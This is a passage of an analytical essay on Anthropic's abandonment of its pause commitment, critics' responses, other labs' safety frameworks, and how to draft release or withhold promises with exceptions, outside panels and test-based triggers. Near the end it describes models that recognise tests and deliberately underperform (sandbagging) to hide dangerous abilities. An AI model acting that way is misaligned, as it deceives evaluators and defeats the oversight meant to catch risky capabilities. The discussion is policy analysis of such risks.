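Most serious critics do not argue that Anthropic should have kept the promise whatever happened. Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objects that Anthropic gained from a promise it did not keep. He says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers.

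In 2023, a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. After version 3.0 of the policy came out, Hubinger said he had only been describing where the lines were, not promising that Anthropic would never move them. His defence is consistent with the literal exchange, but someone reading his reply in 2023 would probably have believed that the company meant to stop at those lines.

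Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more open to strict rules. If he is right about the last of these, the largest harm from the broken promise would be the absence of regulation that governments might otherwise have passed, which would also be the hardest harm to measure.

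Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he was surprised by how few people specified who had promised what and who had made important decisions because of it. This is a fair point, since courts ask for similar evidence when someone claims to have relied on a promise, and general disappointment would not be enough. But people rarely keep records of why they took a job or didn't campaign for a law.

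Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that the first version and many employees' statements had given "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 reflects. Thomas thought this showed poor judgement, including his own. He said the policy had played some part in recruitment, but talk of not pushing AI capabilities forward had mattered more. He also thinks version 3.0 is a better policy. His admission is the best evidence that critics had not simply misread a footnote, because he had reasons to defend his employer.

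The critics' other main objection is that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could not rewrite its policy at will, because the change took him about a year of effort. That shows there were real obstacles inside the company, which has some value, but they all came from Anthropic's own staff and directors. In Schelling's terms, the company had made no bet with an outsider that it would lose by changing its mind.

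Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a threshold could set off an alarm and stop development. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, feared that removing the thresholds would lead to a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger grows gradually and no single moment makes anyone act.

### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options Anthropic had if it could not build the required safeguards in time. It could keep the promise and pause, but it would then fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the exception, but it would then have a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why and add other measures.

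They prefer the third option because they think being honest about constraints is better than leaving in place a commitment the company will not follow. They had already thought a pause unlikely. They also value the Risk Reports, since no other frontier company explained in such a structured way why it went ahead with its models, including internal ones.

Their comparison is persuasive about honesty but leaves out timing. In February, Anthropic did not yet have to choose among the three options, because it said that no model had crossed the relevant thresholds. It could have published the new reports and goals at once and kept the old promise until it came due. Karnofsky considered this but rejected it because he thought two incompatible plans would confuse staff, and dropping the promise at the last moment would teach other companies to scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.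 Early notice also gave employees and customers time to react. But it meant that Anthropic never had to announce that it was going ahead with a particular dangerous model despite its promise.

Williams and Freund still worry that a public finding of unacceptably high risk will not have the same effect as a pause, and that Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own work. They think it could have made more promises that did not depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys its most capable models. These would require little of Anthropic and would be easy to check.

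Some evidence suggests that goals without penalties still get results. By April, Anthropic had launched the ambitious security research projects on its list. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it also finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months before the target date. Anthropic compared the system with the outsiders it pays to find such flaws. But Anthropic had picked goals it expected to reach, so these early results are little evidence of whether it would meet a goal that required it to give up revenue.

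### Whether other labs followed

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's.

The clearest case since then is OpenAI, which instead applied its framework more strictly in the summer and autumn of 2026, when it paused some training and delayed a model. It had already allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, so it did not need Anthropic's example to give itself that option. Meta's case is unclear because it had switched to a differently named framework by October.

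Two companies are too few to settle the question for all eleven. Someone would have to compare each framework before and after February 24, then look for signs that Anthropic's decision caused any weakening, because competition and government pressure could have led companies to weaken their policies anyway.

### Unsafe, too costly or never binding

Anthropic's official explanation is that keeping the promise could have made the world less safe. Its case rests on what rivals and governments would do, not on a newly discovered danger in pausing itself. Karnofsky has also said that he never thought it a good idea for one company to commit to pausing alone, and that the prospects for regulation had looked poor for some time. By his account, the promise was a mistake from the start, though others at Anthropic may have changed their minds as they watched the government do little.

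If safety was the real reason, Anthropic should push hard for rules that would make every lab pause together. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that it was doing less than its own argument called for. It has since done more. It plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026). In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and wrote that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. But critics question how strict Anthropic wants the rules to be. Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a leaked draft bill from the company was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

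Anthropic may also have found the promise too expensive to keep. It relaxed its security standard in the month it had to meet it, and removed a research threshold two weeks after saying that the threshold was hard to rule out. Karnofsky himself said a declaration could have been extremely damaging to the company. But Anthropic has also made large sacrifices that no promise required. It kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, and has said it delayed training a recent model for security reasons. Its internal estimates of what a pause would have cost and how much it would have reduced the risk would help show which consideration weighed more.

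Anthropic's promise seems to have had enough force to shape how the company worked and judged its models, but not enough to make it pause. The policy's text best supports the view that the promise never bound Anthropic, since the company could always revise the policy and had written in an exception. Karnofsky's own account of the pressure on staff counts against this view, because people don't strain to stay below a threshold unless they expect crossing it to have consequences.

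On this evidence, the best explanation is that Anthropic withdrew the promise because it had become too burdensome to keep. The earlier requirements were manageable, but the next ones would have required a long pause. The safety argument may well be sincere, and even correct, but a company that believes its own success is good for the world will see most promises that seriously hinder it as unsafe. Memos and drafts from 2025 could change this assessment, especially if they showed that Anthropic's leaders had once planned for a pause or had told investors that none would happen.

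The question came closer to a test in November 2026. METR, which had access to a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The company based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, and did not think that its newest released model had crossed the threshold by itself.

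Anthropic had rewritten this threshold in April and again in July, so it is not exactly the same as the one in the old policy. But under the old policy, the company would probably have had to choose between pausing and using the exception. Anthropic announced the crossing before any released model had clearly reached the threshold, which fits Karnofsky's claim that honesty is easier without a heavy penalty. METR's finding suggests that the announcement may still have come months late.

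The announcement also affects Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model while it is clearly ahead. The company now expects to build such a model, so whether the promise applies depends mainly on whether it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. With OpenAI close behind, Anthropic can reasonably say it lacks that evidence. If it did gain a clear lead and went ahead without the strong safety argument it has promised, its claim that it dropped the old commitment for safety reasons would be very hard to believe. A long and expensive delay would be good evidence for that claim, and Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if one happens.

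## How to write a promise that allows for bad news

Anthropic put the exception to its pause commitment in a footnote and could still rewrite both. Clearer wording would have shown employees and critics how much they could rely on the commitment, though it would not have made a long pause any easier. A lab that wants people to plan around its promise to release or withhold a model should settle six things in advance.

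| Part of the promise | What it should settle | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The promise itself | The exact model, form of release, licence and date | The lab publishes a smaller or older model and says it kept its word |
| Trigger for an exception | What finding lets the lab delay or refuse | Any worry will do, or the lab must choose between a dangerous release and a broken promise |
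| Judge | Who decides whether the trigger applies | The lab rules on its own excuse |
| Publication | What the lab discloses when it uses the exception | Outsiders can't tell a safety delay from a commercial one |
| Notice of changes | How early the lab announces new rules, and which models they cover | The lab changes a rule just before it would have to follow it |
| Expiry | When the promise ends or comes up for review | It ends without warning, as the Swiss franc floor did, or outlives the conditions it was written for |

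Vague triggers cause a lot of trouble. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse. As the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *Scaling AI Safely*, reasonable people will disagree about what is substantial, and a developer may exploit the ambiguity to avoid costly safeguards. For example, OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its new monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

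It also matters who judges whether a model is safe. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI brings in outside testers only if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. The framework also doesn't say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, so the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

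Labs often announce policy changes only after making them. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises only the notice California requires, which can come up to 30 days after a change. A developer who had relied on the old policy could therefore learn of the new one a month after it took effect.

### If-then commitments

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky explained how to write a trigger. In an if-then commitment, a lab promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment or development if it needs more time to build them.

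Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make them, but a model that could replace an expert adviser would help anyone who had access to it. His "tripwire" is a model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines this person having a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

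If a model reaches the tripwire, the lab may deploy it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting this advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A lab that can't do both should not deploy or even store the model, so in practice it would probably have to pause development when warning signs appeared.

People can agree on such a rule even if they disagree about when dangerous models will arrive. Those who think they will arrive soon can expect safeguards soon, and those who doubt they will ever arrive give up little beyond the cost of testing. Karnofsky thinks this kind of rule works better for sudden catastrophes than for harms that build up through many small incidents.

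Nobody can run the ideal test, which would ask novices to make a real weapon with the model's help. Researchers could instead give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless substitute. They could also have a human expert play the part of the model over chat, see where novices most need help, and turn those exchanges into test questions. The most common tests in 2024 checked whether a model could answer questions about chemistry and biology. A model that can't answer them probably couldn't advise a weapon maker, but one that can might still be unable to guide someone through months of laboratory work.

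A lab can set its trigger below the capability it fears, because training continues while tests are run. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and the company aimed for a sixfold safety margin so that it could keep training during the tests.

Karnofsky suggests committing not to release the weights of any model that reaches the tripwire, since users can remove an open model's safeguards. But he does not settle whether this is always right. Some risks might justify stronger safeguards on a closed model without being serious enough to justify giving up the benefits of an open one.

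An if-then commitment is also weak if nobody has written the "then". OpenAI's framework calls for halting development of any model with Critical capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had paused many activities involving Astra but let others continue if they met new security requirements.

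OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with stronger protections, described in the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The company took the danger seriously, but it wrote many of the detailed requirements after it had the model, when each one could delay its own work.

### Two exceptions for careless rivals

A lab may also want an exception for when holding back achieves little because a rival is going ahead anyway. Under a METR template that Karnofsky reproduces in his Carnegie Endowment paper, a developer may continue only if it has strong reason to think that others are moving ahead with comparably dangerous models, and has exhausted other ways to reduce the risk. The developer must also work with governments on limits for every lab, including itself, and tell its employees, its board and the authorities "that our scaling was no longer safe, and that we should be accountable".

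OpenAI's version says it may relax its own requirements in an area if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

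METR's template requires a lab to admit that it is doing something dangerous. OpenAI's clause lets the company proceed only if it concludes that it is adding little danger. That sounds safer, but it gives the company a reason to reach that conclusion. OpenAI must also stay more protective than its rival, which demands little if the rival has almost no safeguards. But OpenAI has to tell the public, whereas METR's template requires a lab to be open only with its staff, its board and governments.

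Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause when it appeared in April 2025. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentioned only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it. Outsiders can test a released model but may know of an unreleased one only through rumours.

A less noticed passage, which could matter more, has OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness could therefore affect an ordinary decision without OpenAI formally using the exception or announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

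Both passages come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. OpenAI does not seem to have published its planned revision by early December 2026.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A lab could also promise to do more if its rivals do the same. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan under which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be or how a lab would pass the check.

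Each lab would need to know whether its rivals had a model past the limit, whether they were still training it, and whether their safeguards met the standard. It can't learn this reliably from their public products, so it would need inspectors, records of computing use or a government that collected the information. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI therefore calls for government measures to make monitoring and coordination easier.

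The checks don't have to be perfect. Suppose the two labs in the earlier example, where both prefer to be first, have promised to wait. Each earns 3 if both keep the promise. If B cheats and A notices in time, A races too and B earns 1. If A doesn't notice in time, B earns 4. B therefore does better by keeping its promise as long as A has more than a one in three chance of noticing in time. If being first were worth 10 instead of 4, that chance would have to be more than about 78%.

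Starting an agreement to stop may be harder than checking that labs keep it. If each lab promises to stop only after the other has stopped, both can keep going forever without breaking their word. The lab that goes first may also have to show inspectors its models and security before its rivals reveal anything. One remedy is for every lab to sign the same text and leave it with a third party, to take effect only once all have signed. The first to sign then gives up little if the others refuse. But a lab that expects to win the race may never sign, and one refusal blocks the agreement.

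A promise to release a model is much easier to check if it depends on what rivals have released. If a lab says it will publish its weights once a rival has published an equally capable model, anyone with enough computing power can download the rival's model and test it.

### Promising an outcome or a procedure

A lab can promise an outcome, such as "we will open this model by June", or a procedure, such as "we will publish the tests and an outside body's decision by June".

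Developers would usually prefer that the lab promise an outcome, because if they believe the promise, they can hire people, build tools and sign up customers before June. But the lab can't safely keep that promise if the tests go badly.

A lab can keep the procedural promise whatever the tests show, because it can publish bad news without releasing the model. This also makes penalties simpler, because a penalty for hiding the decision, unlike one for failing to release, can be very large without pushing the lab into a dangerous release.

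Developers get less certainty from a procedure, but they know when they will have an answer. In the earlier example, where building tools costs them 4, they gain 6 if the release is certain. If the outside body has a 90% chance of approving it, building at once earns them 5.1 on average. If they instead spend 1 on design now and the other 3 only after approval, they gain 6 if the body approves and lose 1 if it refuses, for an average of 5.3. Waiting works only if starting later doesn't lose them customers.

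A procedure is worth little to developers if an outside body can block the release for any reason. A better promise requires the lab to publish the weights by a fixed date unless a named body finds a danger the promise specifies.

### Rewriting a blunt promise

Suppose a lab launches a model called M on January 1 and says, "We will open this model within six months." It could promise this instead:

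1. **Promise.** We will publish the full weights of M, in the version we launched on January 1, under the Apache 2.0 licence by June 30.
2. **Exception.** We will keep the weights closed if an outside panel estimates that publishing them would do more harm than good. The panel will count only harm from weapons of mass destruction and major cyberattacks, and only what M would add to the open models already available.
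3. **Judge.** We name the panel's five members today and cannot remove them. They will have the weights and will try to make M as dangerous as they can. They must decide by May 31 but may take 60 more days once, which moves our deadline to August 29. They must then decide on the evidence they have.
4. **Publication.** The panel will publish its decision, estimates, reasons and test results. It may withhold details that would help attackers, but must show them to government testers.
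5. **Cost.** From July 1 until we publish the weights, we will pay our profit from selling access to M into a fund for developers who registered plans to use them.
6. **Changes.** We will give 90 days' notice before changing these rules for later models. We will not change them for M.
7. **Expiry.** The panel will review a refusal every six months. This promise ends two years from today.

In the earlier example, publishing is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 15, or about 6.7%. Suppose the panel initially puts that chance at 10%, and each test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

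If M passes the first test, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 2.4%. The panel clears M, and the lab has to publish the weights by June 30. If the lab then decides that M is too valuable to give away, no exception lets it withhold the weights.

If M fails one test and passes another, the chance that it is dangerous is 16.5%, which is too high. The panel can then use its extra 60 days to run a third test. If M passes, the chance falls to 4.2% and the lab publishes the weights by the end of August, but if it fails, the chance rises to 61% and the lab does not publish them. These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent, so three versions of the same biology quiz would not be enough.

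In the hardest case, M clearly has a dangerous ability, but a rival has already published a model that is as capable overall. The panel should test the two models side by side in the dangerous area, because the rival's model may still be weaker in biology, for example. If they match there, publishing M might add a loss of only 20 instead of 150. But the benefit may also be smaller, say 3 instead of 10, because developers can already use the rival's model. Publishing would then do a net 17 units of harm, and the panel should refuse. If the added loss were only 1, publishing would do a net 2 units of good, and the panel should clear it. A lab that says its release would do little harm because of a rival's model should accept that the release would also do less good.

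OpenAI's clause would be hard to satisfy in this case because the company would have to stay more protective than its rival, and users can strip the safeguards from both sets of weights.

### Whether an exception becomes an excuse

The main objection is that a lab will use any exception it has. That is a good reason to distrust exceptions like Zuckerberg's for Llama, which let the company that might profit from closing a model decide whether it is too dangerous to open. Meta's later board review helps only if the directors are willing to disagree with him.

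An outside panel takes the decision away from the lab, but the lab can still influence the panel by picking its members, delaying their access or offering them work later. In November 2026, OpenAI described a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and publication. This suggests a lab can give outsiders close access while trying to protect their independence. But a release panel also needs the power to decide, and the lab has to give it that power before anyone knows the results.

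Published reasons let specialists check whether a delay fits the evidence. OpenAI's framework allows the company to redact or summarise its results to protect safety or intellectual property. A release promise should allow redactions for safety only, so that readers can rule out a commercial motive.

The cost clause reduces what the lab gains from a false alarm. The lab is still somewhat tempted to raise one, because keeping M closed also stops rivals from building on it. But if the payment were much larger, the lab would press the panel to clear a model that the panel should refuse. Giving up the profit from M is a reasonable compromise because the lab can still cover the cost of running it.

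These measures would not stop every false excuse, but they would make one much harder to give. Instead of just announcing that a model has raised safety concerns, a lab would have to persuade independent experts, let others examine the experts' reasons and give up money while it waited.

### What unreliable tests do to a trigger

Even an honest panel can apply a trigger only as well as its tests allow. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published that November, describes a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk and linking it to what models can do. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people may later find better ways to draw them out.

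One response is to treat a model as past a threshold when the lab can't rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has done this. It took this approach to Astra in August.

This rule is sensible in a promise to hold back, because a false alarm delays the lab's product and so gives the lab a strong reason to resolve the doubt. The same rule could make a promise to release worthless. Karnofsky expects that nobody will ever fully rule out dangerous capabilities in a model. As models get better at the easy tests, a lab could truthfully say that it can't rule them out in any strong model it builds. The rewritten promise therefore requires the panel to estimate the harm and decide by a deadline, even though its estimate will rest partly on judgement.

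Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. A model may deliberately do badly when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework requires it either to find a way to draw out the hidden ability or to assume a cautious upper limit for it. Suppose half of dangerous models would hide their ability, so each test catches only 40% of all dangerous models. If M passes a test, the chance that it is dangerous is 6.9% instead of 2.4%, which is slightly too high for M to be published. Running more tests may not help much, because a model that recognises one may recognise the next.

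A panel that has the weights can train the model directly on dangerous tasks, which should make an ability harder to hide. The six months of hosted use before the deadline also provide evidence from real users, although the safeguards may keep those users from discovering the worst the model can do.

Some triggers depend on conditions outside the model rather than on its behaviour. Karnofsky points out that controls on key materials and technologies, such as DNA synthesis, might stop people from making some weapons even if they had expert advice. A lab worried about biological misuse could promise to publish a model once suppliers had adopted specified controls, and inspectors could check the controls by placing test orders.
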